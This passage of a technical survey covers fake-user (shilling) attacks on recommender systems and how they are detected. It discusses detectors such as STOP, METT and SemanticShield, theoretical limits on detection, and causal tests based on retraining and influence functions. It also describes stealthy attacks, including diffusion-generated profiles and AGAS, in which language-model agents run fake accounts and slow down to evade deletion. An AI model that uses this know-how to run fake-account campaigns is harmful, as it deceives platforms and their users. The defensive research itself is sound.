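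The tests of STOP used 450 poisoned datasets, made by adding fake users to three collections of ratings. Except in one group of tests, STOP caught at least 97.5% of the fake users and flagged at most 1% of the honest users in every comparison. A neural network called CNN-BAG also caught nearly all the fake users but flagged up to 12.5% of the honest ones.

However, STOP relies on finding a group of fake users, so it can miss attacks that use only a few. With three fake users among the 2,848 accounts of the Douban dataset, it missed all three in four of the nine attack settings. With six, it missed all of them in one setting. Feng and colleagues argue that such small attacks do little damage because they hardly lower the overall quality of recommendations, but overall quality is a poor measure of how many people see the target item.

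Another way to find a group of fake users is to look for the item they target. *Meet trick with trick* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called METT. It first applies causal inference to measures of unfairness in individual and group behaviour, to separate meaningful links between users and items from accidental ones. It then tries to identify the target item early, and finally separates fake users from honest ones who behave similarly, allowing for some noise at the boundary. Knowing the target makes the last step much easier, because most honest users have never interacted with any given obscure item.

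METT was tested on artificial attacks and real data. Compared with competing detectors, it reduced false positive rates by an average of 17% to 26% across four families of attack, with the smallest reduction against optimised profiles. For mixtures of attacks, its average advantage was 10% for promotion and 20% for demotion. These figures are relative to other detectors and don't show how many honest users METT flags. If they are relative reductions, a cut of 21% would lower a false positive rate of 5% to about 4%, which is still 40,000 in every million honest users. In the real data, METT also found honest users with duplicate behaviour, so a strong resemblance between two accounts doesn't prove that either is fake.

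### Asking a language model to read the profile

All these methods represent items only as numbers. SemanticShield also uses item titles and descriptions, because a fake user's filler items may not make sense as one person's choices. A parent might watch both slasher films and cartoons for toddlers, but a history of forty unrelated films is harder to explain.

Having the language model read every profile would be expensive, so Li and colleagues first filter the users. They select those who are very close to at least one other user after principal component analysis, and those with a high share of unpopular items. They treat everyone else as honest. The language model then reads the selected users' histories, along with some guidance on how real users of the service behave.

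The SemanticShield paper describes tests of two language models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used without further training, scores each user's history from 1 to 5, and users who score below 3 count as fake. SemanticShield uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the model wrote several answers about each profile. It was rewarded for a correct verdict, the required format and numbered reasoning, and penalized if its reasoning contradicted its verdict. The penalty was larger for missing a fake user than for flagging an honest one.

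The tests used film ratings from MovieLens-1M, news clicks from the MIND dataset and Amazon clothing reviews. There was one fake user for every 100 honest users, and the fake users promoted five randomly chosen items. The table gives detection rates followed by false positive rates, averaged over two simple attacks and four newer ones.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
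| GAGE | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| CBS | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield's training data contained fake users made by the same six attack methods, which inflates these results. Li and colleagues therefore also tested it on two attacks that were absent from the training data, and it caught between 96.7% and 100% of those fake users. This is good evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to the original six methods.

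The tests seem to have used few fake users. Nearly all the detection rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each was measured on about 60 fake accounts. A detector that misses 5% of fakes on average would have almost a one in twenty chance of catching all 60.

Removing the flagged accounts did little harm to recommendations. On the film data, a measure of how often people were shown items they had actually chosen was 34.65% with clean data, 34.34% under attack and 34.50% after the removal. The attack had barely lowered this measure, so the recovery doesn't show how far the removal pushed the target items back down.

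The method also depends on its filters. A fake user who does not closely resemble any other user and rates mostly popular items never reaches the language model. An attacker could also use a language model to choose filler items that one person would plausibly like.

### The most that one profile can reveal

However good the detector, there is a limit to what it can achieve by looking at one profile at a time. Let P(x) be the share of honest users who have a particular profile x, and Q(x) the share of fake users who have it. The total variation distance between the two groups is

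d = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible profiles. The distance is 0 if every profile is equally common in both groups, and 1 if no profile occurs in both.

A detector that judges profiles one by one amounts to a list A of profiles that it flags. Its detection rate is the share of fake users whose profiles are on the list, Q(A), and its false positive rate is the share of honest users whose profiles are on it, P(A). The difference is

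Q(A) − P(A) = the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all x in A

This sum is largest when the list contains exactly those profiles that are more common among fake users than among honest ones. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive differences between them add up to the same amount as the negative ones, and each amount is half the total in the formula for d. So for every detector,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ d

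Deciding doubtful cases at random doesn't help, because the result is an average over several lists that each satisfy the limit. If d is 0.05 and a platform accepts a false positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 6% of the fake users, even if it knows exactly how common every profile is in both groups.

Test results also give a lower bound on d. SemanticShield catches all the fakes in the film data and flags 0.07% of honest users, so the distance between the groups in that test must be about 0.999 or more. The limit matters only if attackers can make d small, and these fakes were almost completely different from honest users, although some came from quite recent attacks.

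The distance d also depends on the data the detector has. Adding item descriptions, login times or network addresses can never reduce d, because a detector can ignore them. Two profiles with identical ratings may differ in all of these, and SemanticShield gets some of its advantage from using one of them.

### Does an effective fake have to look different?

A fake user arguably has to do something unusual to have any effect, above all promote the target item. In the Yelp data discussed earlier, which has 11,534 users, the average business has about 20 ratings, so fewer than 0.2% of honest users have rated it. If a defender knows that such a business is the target, flagging everyone who gave it a top rating catches every fake user who did so and fewer than 0.2% of honest users. The distance is then above 0.99.

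The defender usually doesn't know the target, though. If the target could be any of 25,229 businesses, praise for one obscure restaurant is weak evidence against an account, because many honest users have a favourite that hardly anyone else has rated. The same fake profile can be easy or nearly impossible to spot, depending on whether the defender knows the target.

The rest of the profile doesn't have to be unusual either. Under matrix factorization, a fake user is more effective when it resembles many honest users, so an attacker can copy a typical real profile, which has about 44 ratings in the Yelp data, and add one rating.

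A better argument against the limit is that a detector can examine profiles in groups. Suppose an attacker picks one honest user at random and copies that profile 58 times. Each copy on its own follows the same distribution as honest profiles, so d is 0 and no detector that judges single profiles can do better than chance. But 58 identical profiles of 44 ratings each are practically impossible among honest users, and a simple search for duplicates would find them.

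A careful attacker would copy 58 different people instead. Even then, small differences add up. If n profiles are drawn independently, the distance between a fake group and an honest group of that size can be as large as

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.05 and n = 58, that is about 0.95, so the ceiling barely limits detection, though no detector is guaranteed to reach it. The formula also applies to a defender who is given 58 accounts and only has to decide whether they are all fake or all honest. On a platform, the defender has to find those 58 among all the other users. With so many possible groups to check, some groups of honest users will look coordinated by chance.

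Fake users are easier to find when they share a target item, because the defender can check each item for a sudden group of new raters who score it highly. However, items that become popular for genuine reasons also attract such groups. Small groups are the hardest to find, as STOP's failures with three and six fake users show, and a small group may be enough to promote an obscure item.

### Fake profiles built to look honest

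Researchers who study attacks have recently tried to make fake users that blend in, both individually and as a group. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack, DLDA, in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on a quarter of the real data and uses it to generate new profiles. A penalty during training discourages profiles that are too similar to each other.

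They reported anomaly scores for the fake users instead of detection rates, and the table shows four of these for the MovieLens-100k film ratings. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a user lies from the centre of the honest users, allowing for how much honest users vary in each direction. The density score measures how tightly packed the data is around the user. The other two scores come from a one-class support vector machine, which is a detector trained only on honest users, and from a graph-based detector.

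| Score | More normal if | Honest users, average | DLDA fakes, average | Variance of honest users compared with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | lower | 1.63 | 1.13 | 12 times as large |
| Density | higher | 0.69 | 0.82 | 23 times as large |
| One-class support vector machine | higher | −2.25 | 8.24 | 19 times as large |
| Graph-based detector | lower | 1.36 | 0.81 | 19 times as large |

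The average fake user looks more normal than the average honest user on all four measures, so a detector that searches for outliers would flag eccentric honest users first and fake users last. The fakes also vary much less than honest users. A detector could in principle exploit this, as STOP tries to do with its inner sphere.

A detector that flags the range of Mahalanobis distances containing 95% of the fakes would also flag about 31% of honest users. If it may flag only 1% of honest users, it would catch about 5% of the fakes. This rough calculation assumes that the distances in both groups follow bell curves with the reported averages and variances. The fakes' lack of variety therefore helps little in judging a single account by this measure, though combining several measures might work better.

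It is harder to judge from these data how varied a group of fake users is, because MovieLens-100k has so few users that a 1% attack consists of about nine fakes. Qiao and colleagues also found that a simple classifier trained to tell fake users from real ones was more certain about DLDA's profiles than about those of an older attack called CLeaR, so DLDA was not the hardest attack to detect by every measure.

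The attack's effect on recommendations was also modest. In one of its best results relative to earlier attacks, on the larger MovieLens-1M dataset, it raised the hit ratio of unpopular target items in top-50 lists from 0.04% to 0.83%. The best competing attack raised it to 0.39%.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, an attack in which language-model agents run a group of fake accounts. A coordinating agent gives the accounts different roles and pauses some of them so that they don't all act alike. It also checks for signs that the platform is discarding their ratings and slows the attack if it finds any. A platform that visibly deletes ratings may therefore be helping the attacker avoid detection.

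They ran five detectors against AGAS and three earlier attacks. BaseDetect uses profile statistics, PCASelectUsers uses principal component analysis, DHAGCN uses graph neighbourhoods, and GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups. The table gives the detection rates on MovieLens-100k.

| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseDetect | 92.0% | 90.5% | 89.2% | 34.5% |
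| DHAGCN | 91.0% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 33.0% |
| PCASelectUsers | 79.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 29.5% |
| GAGE | 63.0% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 31.0% |
| MD-CBA | 61.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 30.0% |

On the other four datasets, the detection rates for AGAS were between 26% and 33%. AGAS was also more effective than other attacks. Against one matrix factorization model on MovieLens-100k, it put an unpopular target item into the top ten for 4% of test users, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack.

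These results look rather strange alongside the other figures Nguyen and colleagues published. For BaseDetect, they report that 36% of the accounts flagged in the AGAS test were fake and that 38.5% of all verdicts were correct. Combined with the detection rate, these figures imply that the test contained about 106 honest users for every 100 fakes and that the detector flagged 61 of the honest users. That is a false positive rate of about 58%, well above the detection rate. The same calculation for PoisonRec gives 185 honest users per 100 fakes and a false positive rate of about 5%, so the two tests don't seem to have used the same mix of accounts.

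If the figures are right, AGAS's accounts could still be distinguished from honest ones. The difference between the two rates means d was at least 0.23 in that test, and a defender could do better than chance by reversing BaseDetect's verdicts. Like DLDA's fakes, these accounts would then look more normal than real people. But a reversed detector would still flag about 42% of honest users, so no platform could use it to remove accounts.

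None of the five detectors in this comparison uses a language model to read item descriptions, and Li and colleagues did not test SemanticShield on DLDA or AGAS. It is therefore unknown whether a language model would classify these fake profiles as coherent.

### What a detection rate means among a million accounts

A high detection rate can be misleading when fake users are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and uses a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 fake users and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts belong to honest users. The detector's accuracy, the share of all accounts it classifies correctly, is still 99.0%, but a detector that never flags anyone would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

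The next table applies measured rates from SemanticShield and its competitors to the same platform, assuming the rates would be the same there. The last row shows the best possible result when d is 0.05 and the false positive rate is 1%.

| Detector and source of the rates | Fake users flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticShield, films | 1,000 | 699 | 59% |
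| SemanticShield, clothing | 997 | 5,095 | 16% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, clothing | 916 | 22,877 | 4% |
| PCA-VarSelect, films | 214 | 167,732 | 0.1% |
| Any detector, d = 0.05 | 60 | 9,990 | 0.6% |

SemanticShield's detection rate and false positive rate each differ by less than half a percentage point between films and clothing, yet it would flag seven times as many honest users on clothing. At this scale, the false positive rate matters more than the detection rate. Published tests measure the false positive rate under easier conditions, because they usually contain a much higher proportion of fakes. The SemanticShield tests had one fake for every hundred honest users, and the AGAS tests seem to have had one fake for every one or two honest users.

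There is also little evidence that the rates would hold outside the benchmarks. In most benchmarks, including all 450 of STOP's test datasets, researchers generate the fake users with published attack programs. A detector that does well on them has learned to recognise the output of those programs, and real attackers may use other methods. The benchmarks also treat everyone in the original dataset as honest, though some of them may be undetected fakes. If a detector flags one of those, the test counts it as an error.

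Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on real data from Amazon and two Chinese platforms, Dianping and JD. They found accounts with extreme ratings and self-contradictory reviews, which are reasonable grounds for suspicion. But nobody knows which of those accounts were fake, so these data cannot provide a detection rate.

A platform can reduce the number of wrongly flagged users by requiring a second test before it removes anyone. In the example with 900 fakes and 9,990 honest users, a second detector with the same rates would still flag 810 of the fakes but only about 100 of the honest users, provided that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. They probably won't if they read the same profiles, because both may flag a real person with eccentric tastes and miss a fake user copied from a real person. A test of how an account affects other people's recommendations would use different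 evidence, so it might not repeat those mistakes.

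## What an intervention is and what it can show

To find out how a group of accounts affects other people's recommendations, a platform has to change something and measure the response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a standard definition of an intervention. The entry describes a system with equations that each state how one quantity depends on others. An intervention replaces the equation for one quantity with a value the experimenter chooses and leaves the other equations unchanged.

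In a recommender, the training data depend on who opens accounts and what they do. The model depends on the training data, and each person's list of recommendations depends on the model and their profile. Deleting seven accounts from the training data changes the data directly, rather than through what users do. The training program and the other profiles stay the same, so any change in the lists comes from the deletion or from randomness in training.

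Comparing cases as they happen to occur, without intervening, can be misleading. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the search engine Bing. People clicked the second advertisement on a page 7.5% of the time when Bing's model predicted many clicks on the top advertisement, and 6.2% when it predicted few, so a popular top advertisement seemed to help the one below it. The result reversed when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by how many clicks the model predicted on the second advertisement. Where it predicted few, the second advertisement's click rate was 4.8% below a popular top advertisement and 5.1% below an unpopular one. Where it predicted many, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely reason for the reversal is that people who are searching for something to buy click more on every advertisement. Bottou and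 colleagues warn that another hidden cause could reverse the result again.

Songs that attract many new accounts may climb faster than others, but this doesn't show that fake users caused the climb. A film that features a song can bring in new accounts and honest listeners at the same time. Medical trials deal with hidden causes like this by assigning treatments at random. A platform doesn't need random assignment for this purpose, because it can train the same recommender twice, once with the suspected accounts and once without them.

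### The effect of a group on an item

Let D be all the training data, S a group of users and t an item. The effect of the group on the item is

effect(S, t) = HR(t, D) − HR(t, D without S)

where HR(t, D) is the hit ratio of t after training on D. Both hit ratios must refer to the same fixed panel of users, none of whom belongs to S. Otherwise the difference would partly reflect a change in whose lists the platform is counting. A positive effect means that the group promotes the item, and a negative one means that it demotes it.

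The attack experiments described earlier measured this quantity for groups the researchers had created. On the Yelp data, for example, a group of about 58 fake accounts had an average effect of about 22 percentage points. In *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat fake users like the drug in a medical trial, with the target's place in a user's list as the outcome. They train the model about ten times and record the share of runs in which the target reaches that user's list. They use this measurement to plan attacks, but a defender can use it too.

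A simple recommender illustrates the formula. It takes everyone who liked song A, counts which other songs they liked, and shows the song with the highest count to other people who like A. Five of the accounts that liked A also liked B, four liked C, and seven liked T, so the recommender shows T. If the platform removes those seven accounts, B has the highest count and replaces T. For a panel of listeners who like A, the hit ratio of T falls from 1 to 0, so the group's effect on T is 1. Its effect on B is −1, because B is shown only when the group is removed. Removing just one of the seven leaves T ahead by six to five, so each account on its own has no effect.

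None of this shows that the seven accounts are fake, since seven honest fans of T would have exactly the same effect.

### Four places to intervene

Changing the training data is only one option. The access that an experimenter has often decides which of the others are possible.

| Place | What the experimenter does | Access needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes or adds users or ratings, then retrains | The data and the training program | Which users caused the recommendation? |
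| Test profile | Gives the trained recommender an invented history | A way to submit histories and see the resulting lists | Which items in a history lead to the recommendation? |
| Model internals | Switches off or edits parts of the trained model | The model's stored numbers | Which part of the model produces the recommendation? |
| Live platform | Changes what real people see, or adds test accounts | Control of the platform, or at least some accounts on it | What happens once people and the system respond? |

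In the example, the recommender suggests T for a test profile that contains A, but may not for one without A. This links the recommendation to A but doesn't show which seven accounts caused it.

Editing a trained model takes less compute than retraining it, but it can miss the effect of poisoned data entirely. In the earlier matrix factorization example, a fake account raised Anna's predicted score by changing the target song's vector during training. If the platform then deletes the fake account's own vector, Anna's score stays the same because the song's vector still contains that change.

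*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a way to remove the influence of training data from a generative model without retraining it. The method trains different pieces of the model on different parts of the data, so switching off a piece removes the influence of its data. A platform would have to build its recommender this way from the start, and dividing up the users could reduce accuracy because each piece would learn from fewer of them.

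### Old data and new data

Retraining without some users adds no information to the dataset D that the platform already holds, because both hit ratios follow from D, the choice of S and the training program. If fake and honest users left exactly the same records, retraining would show the same effects for both. The total variation bound on inspection therefore still applies, with the whole dataset in place of a single profile.

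Retraining can still be very useful, because most consequences of a large dataset are hard to see. The 11,534 users in the Yelp data form about 10¹⁵⁷ possible groups of 58, and anyone inspecting them has to guess which oddities matter. Measuring effects narrows the search to groups that change what other people see. A platform can leave an eccentric listener alone if removing that person changes nothing. Fake users copied from real people may look normal, but if they lift a restaurant into many people's lists, retraining without them will reveal the effect.

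An experiment on the live platform produces new data. For instance, the platform could show T to a random sample of people who like A and count how many like T. Retraining cannot provide that count if hardly any honest listeners have heard T yet.

The two kinds of experiment can also give different results for the same accounts. Suppose that the seven accounts put T on top, and six honest listeners then see T and like it, bringing its count to 13. If the platform removes the seven accounts and retrains, T keeps the six honest likes, which are themselves a result of the manipulation. T still beats B's five, so the measured effect is zero. But if the seven accounts had never existed, the recommender would have shown B, and those six listeners might never have come across T.

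*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies this difference mathematically, for learning systems in general rather than recommenders. Replay removes one observation's influence on the learner but keeps all the later data as they were. The live effect is the effect of removing that influence and letting the altered learner collect its later data afresh. The two methods give the same result if the later data do not depend on what the system has learned. Otherwise the results can even have opposite signs, so an observation that seems helpful in replay can be harmful in reality. Rege also proved that replay cannot recover the live effect in general, even with the result of replaying every possible series of later data and the original probability of each series.

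However, the platform can calculate the live effect from its records if the system affects its later data only through what it shows, the platform has recorded the probability of each choice, and every item that the altered system might show also had some chance of appearing originally. It does this by giving more weight to the cases that the altered system would have produced more often. This fails if recommendations also change who visits or what people like in ways that nobody has modelled. It also fails for a recommender that always shows the top song, like the one in the example, because B never had a chance of appearing.

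Bottou and colleagues write that a live experiment typically takes a couple of months and requires a complete implementation of the change. Live experiments can also understate an effect. Suppose a platform gives half of its listeners a recommender trained on everyone and the other half a recommender trained without the seven suspects, and both keep learning from all listeners. People who get T from the full recommender add likes for T to the shared data, and the other recommender may then start to show T as well. This would shrink the difference between the two halves, so the experiment would understate the effect of the seven accounts.

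*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias and reports signs of it on a recommender with millions of users. In that test, some countries got a version that favoured recent content and the rest kept the old version. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose viewing had overlapped more with the treated countries engaged more with the favoured content. This is a correlation between countries, but it is what one would expect if data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations in the others.

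One remedy is to let each recommender learn only from its own listeners. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, this reduced the bias, but training on less data made the recommendations worse, and not always equally for both recommenders. Another remedy is to assign whole clusters of similar listeners to the same recommender, so that most people who influence each other share one. This approach works only as well as the platform can identify those clusters.

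### Telling an effect from noise

Many recommenders start training from random numbers and process the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different lists. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) reports tests of one recommender with many seeds. With nothing else changed, a measure of how high the next chosen item ranked in the top 20 varied from 0.159 to 0.250. A single retraining without the suspected data is therefore weak evidence, because a change in the results could come from the seed.

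The effect of a single training example can be smaller than this noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, removed single images from the training data of small image classifiers and retrained repeatedly. They calculated p-values, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect. With 150 images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when each run started from different random numbers and 0.025 when only the order of the data varied. With 500 colour photographs, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49. A group of users that all push the same item should be much easier to detect than one image, but these results are a good reason to repeat the training.

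Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise. Suppose the hit ratio of T has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. The difference between one run with the suspects and one without them then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Averaging ten such differences reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 points.

Pairing the runs can reduce the noise further. In *LoRIF* (2026), which tests language models, the full and reduced runs in each pair share initial weights and data order. The removed example leaves a gap in its batch, so the later batches don't shift. If pairing gives the two hit ratios a correlation of 0.8, the average of ten differences has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The *LoRIF* experiment used 50 seeds and removed 50 examples one at a time, which took 2,550 training runs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*,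 Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reduce the retraining needed by estimating the size of the training noise and correcting for it. In their tests on image and language models, they matched the accuracy of a standard five-seed check with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

An average can also hide differences between runs. If removing a group makes T appear on every list in half of the runs and on none in the others, the average may look the same as if T had reached half of the panel every time. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found training examples whose removal greatly changed the spread of a model's results without necessarily changing the average. The result of each run is therefore worth reporting.

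Removing any data can change a recommender, even with the same seed. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, eliminated all randomness from training and then changed one randomly chosen interaction, such as a single play of a song. In the four recommenders they tested, which predict a user's next item, the ranked lists changed for all users but accuracy barely changed. For one recommender, a measure of how high the right item ranked fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241. A changed list therefore does not show that the removed user was special. These results also suggest that pairing may cancel less noise in such recommenders than hoped, because a tiny change in the data can change the whole training run.

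### Comparison with random groups

To find out how much change in the recommendation lists is normal, a platform can remove random groups of honest-looking users, retraining the model each time. Each group should be as large as the suspected one, because removing more data generally changes the lists more.

Suppose that the suspected group has a larger effect on T than any of 99 random groups. If it were no different from them, each of the 100 groups would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. In general, if b of m random groups have an effect at least as large as the suspected group's, then

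p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the more obvious b/m is wrong. Here it would give a p-value of zero, but 99 comparisons cannot rule out chance entirely. With ten seeds for each group and ten runs on the full data, the test takes 1,010 training runs, which is realistic for a small recommender but would take a great deal of compute for a large one.

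The result depends heavily on where the random groups come from. In the running example, assume that the sixteen likes come from sixteen different accounts and that T keeps its place in a tie. If the platform removes seven of those sixteen at random, T loses its place in 21% of possible draws, partly because an average draw includes three of the suspects. If it draws the seven from 1,000 accounts, of which only these sixteen affect the list, T loses its place in fewer than one draw in 100,000. The suspects therefore look fairly ordinary compared with other fans of A, even though they look extraordinary compared with accounts in general. The comparison with similar users is usually more informative, since anyone who likes A has more influence on this list than someone who doesn't. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses a control of this kind for classifiers,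 comparing the removal of supposedly influential examples with the removal of random examples from the same class.

The p-value is also valid only if the platform chose its suspects for a reason other than their effect, such as having similar profiles. If it searches thousands of groups and tests the most influential one, that group will have a larger effect than nearly all random groups, even if the platform has no fake users. To correct for this, the platform could run the same search on data it knows is clean and compare the results, or choose the group on one set of training runs and test it on another. The second method removes only the part of this bias that comes from training noise.

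Testing many groups creates a similar problem. Among 1,000 honest groups, about ten will have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, a group would need a p-value of 0.00001 or less to be flagged, which takes at least 99,999 random groups. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics in which researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each and compute p-values as b/m instead. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction can remove them because zero is below any threshold.

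If the platform suspects a group but doesn't know its target, it has to check the effect on every item. For the 25,229 businesses in the Yelp data, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% would require about 500,000 random groups. The platform can use far fewer groups by recording the largest effect that each one has on any item and comparing only these maximums, since each retraining gives new hit ratios for all items. This is a single test however many items there are, so 99 random groups are again enough for a p-value of 0.01. However, the test can miss a modest promotion of one restaurant if removing random users often causes larger shifts elsewhere in the catalogue.

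## Removing users and measuring what changes

Leave-one-out is the most direct way to measure one user's influence. The platform retrains the recommender without that user and compares the new results with the old ones. *Influence in Ratings-Based Recommender Systems* (Rashid, Karypis and Riedl, 2005) uses this idea to build a measure that works with any algorithm, since it needs only the recommender's output.

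### Leaving out one user at a time

*Power of the Few* (Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher, 2019) describes the 2005 measure as the average shift in predicted ratings, over all items, when one profile is missing. Rashid and colleagues applied it to nearest-neighbour recommenders and also tried to predict a user's influence from simple facts about the profile, such as the number of ratings and the popularity of the rated items. *Removing Bad Influence* (Meister, Wegmeth and colleagues) reports that the squared correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.94 for user-based recommenders and 0.99 for item-based ones. In those systems, measuring a user's overall influence therefore adds little to what these simple facts already show, and accounts with many ratings have a lot of influence whether or not they are fake.

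Averaging over all items also gives most of the weight to items that never reach anyone's list. Eskandanian and colleagues therefore compare only the top-ten lists:

influence(u) = Σ (1 − shared items / distinct items on the two lists)

The sum is over all users other than u, and the two lists are the ones each user gets with and without u in the data. If one of ten items changes, the lists share nine items and contain eleven distinct ones, so that user adds 1 − 9/11, or about 0.18, to the sum.

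The experiments used film ratings, job advertisements and book ratings, with a user-based nearest-neighbour method and a form of matrix factorization. In each case a few users had a great deal of influence and most had very little. The top users' influence depended on the model's settings. With matrix factorization, longer vectors increased it in the film data and reduced it in the book data. A platform therefore can't apply one recommender's threshold for suspicious influence to another.

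This score also doesn't depend on which items changed. A fake user who puts the same song on 600 people's lists scores about 109, and so does an honest user who changes a different item on each of 600 lists. The effect on a single item's hit ratio, defined in the previous section, separates the two cases, and the platform can calculate it from the same retraining.

Meister and colleagues, at the University of Siegen, asked whether each user made other people's recommendations better or worse. They removed each user in turn from five datasets of films, music and Amazon products, and trained three kinds of recommender each time. They then recorded how each remaining user's quality score changed. This score is higher when items the person chose appear near the top of the list. After searching for the best measure and cut-off for each dataset and algorithm, they removed the users with the most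 harmful influence all at once. The removed users still received recommendations, but only of the most popular items.

Item-based nearest neighbours gained the most. Removing 3.56% of users raised recommendation quality by 3% on average, and by more than 7% on the MovieLens-1M film ratings. With user-based neighbours, removing 0.61% of users raised quality by only about 0.2%. With matrix factorization, average quality fell, even though only 0.44% of users were removed. Meister and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the algorithm. One possible reason for the drop is that effects measured one user at a time don't simply add up when several users are removed together.

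The study looked for harmful real users and added no fake ones. Its quality score could easily miss a promotion attack. If a fake user causes one song in Anna's recommendations that she would have ignored to be replaced with another that she also ignores, the score stays the same, even if this happens to thousands of listeners.

Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computing time. The Yelp data used earlier would require 11,534 retrainings, which would take about eight days at one minute each. With a million users and an hour per retraining, one machine would need 114 years, not counting repeated runs to average out training noise.

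### Estimating the change without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from the trained model alone. Suppose that training has found the parameters, here the user and item vectors, with the lowest average loss over n examples. The loss on an example measures how badly the model fits it. Let q be any quantity of interest, such as Anna's predicted score for the target song. Removing a training example z changes q by about

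(1/n) · ∇q · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on z. For each parameter, it gives the rate at which that loss rises as the parameter increases. In a fully trained model the gradients of all the examples cancel out, and removing z removes this term from the sum.

H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the removed data's pull on the parameters by the inverse of H gives the change in the parameters. They change a lot in directions where the data constrain them weakly, as with the vector of a song that hardly anyone has rated. H also has entries for pairs of parameters, through which removing one user's data affects other users' vectors. When a fake rating is removed, the song's vector changes, then the vectors of the honest users who rated it, and then the vectors of other songs those users rated.

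The gradient ∇q converts the change in the parameters into a change in q. The factor 1/n appears because z is one of n examples in the average.

The earlier example with Anna shows how the estimate can fail. The target song has two ratings, one from a jazz listener and one from a fake pop fan, so n is 2, and the users' vectors stay fixed. Anna's score is twice the song's pop entry, which makes ∇q equal to 2. The curvature in that direction is 5, so its inverse is 1/5. The fake account rated the song 5 where the model predicts 4, and the gradient of its squared error is −4. The estimate is

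½ · 2 · ⅕ · (−4) = −0.8

so Anna's score should fall from 4 to 3.2. It actually falls to 0. The formula extends a straight line from the model as it stands, and the fake rating itself supplies most of the curvature that the formula assumes will remain.

The next table adds two cases. All the fake accounts are identical, and the 20 honest pop fans have Anna's vector and rate the song 3.

| Ratings from pop fans | Anna's score | After removing one fake | Influence estimate of that | After removing all fakes |
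|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fake | 4.000 | 0.000 | 3.200 | 0.000 |
| 10 fake | 4.878 | 4.865 | 4.866 | 0.000 |
| 10 fake, 20 honest | 3.636 | 3.590 | 3.591 | 2.963 |

With ten fake accounts, the estimate is almost exact but of little use to a defender. Each account seems to contribute about 0.01 to Anna's score, and the ten estimates add up to about 0.12, although the group is responsible for the entire 4.88.

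The Hessian of a real recommender is far too big to store. A matrix factorization model of the Yelp data with 64 numbers per vector has about 2.35 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 5.5 trillion entries. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function*, save computation by updating only the parameters that a deletion affects most. They report that their method is more than 250 times faster than methods that retrain, and that its recommendations are about as good as those of a fully retrained model.

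They also correct an omission in the standard formula. Some recommenders use the interaction data twice, once to train the vectors and again to calculate each prediction. LightGCN, for instance, treats users and items as a network and mixes each user's vector with those of the items that the user has chosen, and the other way round. Deleting a fake account's like of a song changes the song's mixed vector at once, before any retraining, and with it the predictions for other listeners. Zhang and colleagues call this the spillover influence. They estimate the movement of the parameters as

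(1/n) · H⁻¹ · (∇L_direct + ∇L_spillover)

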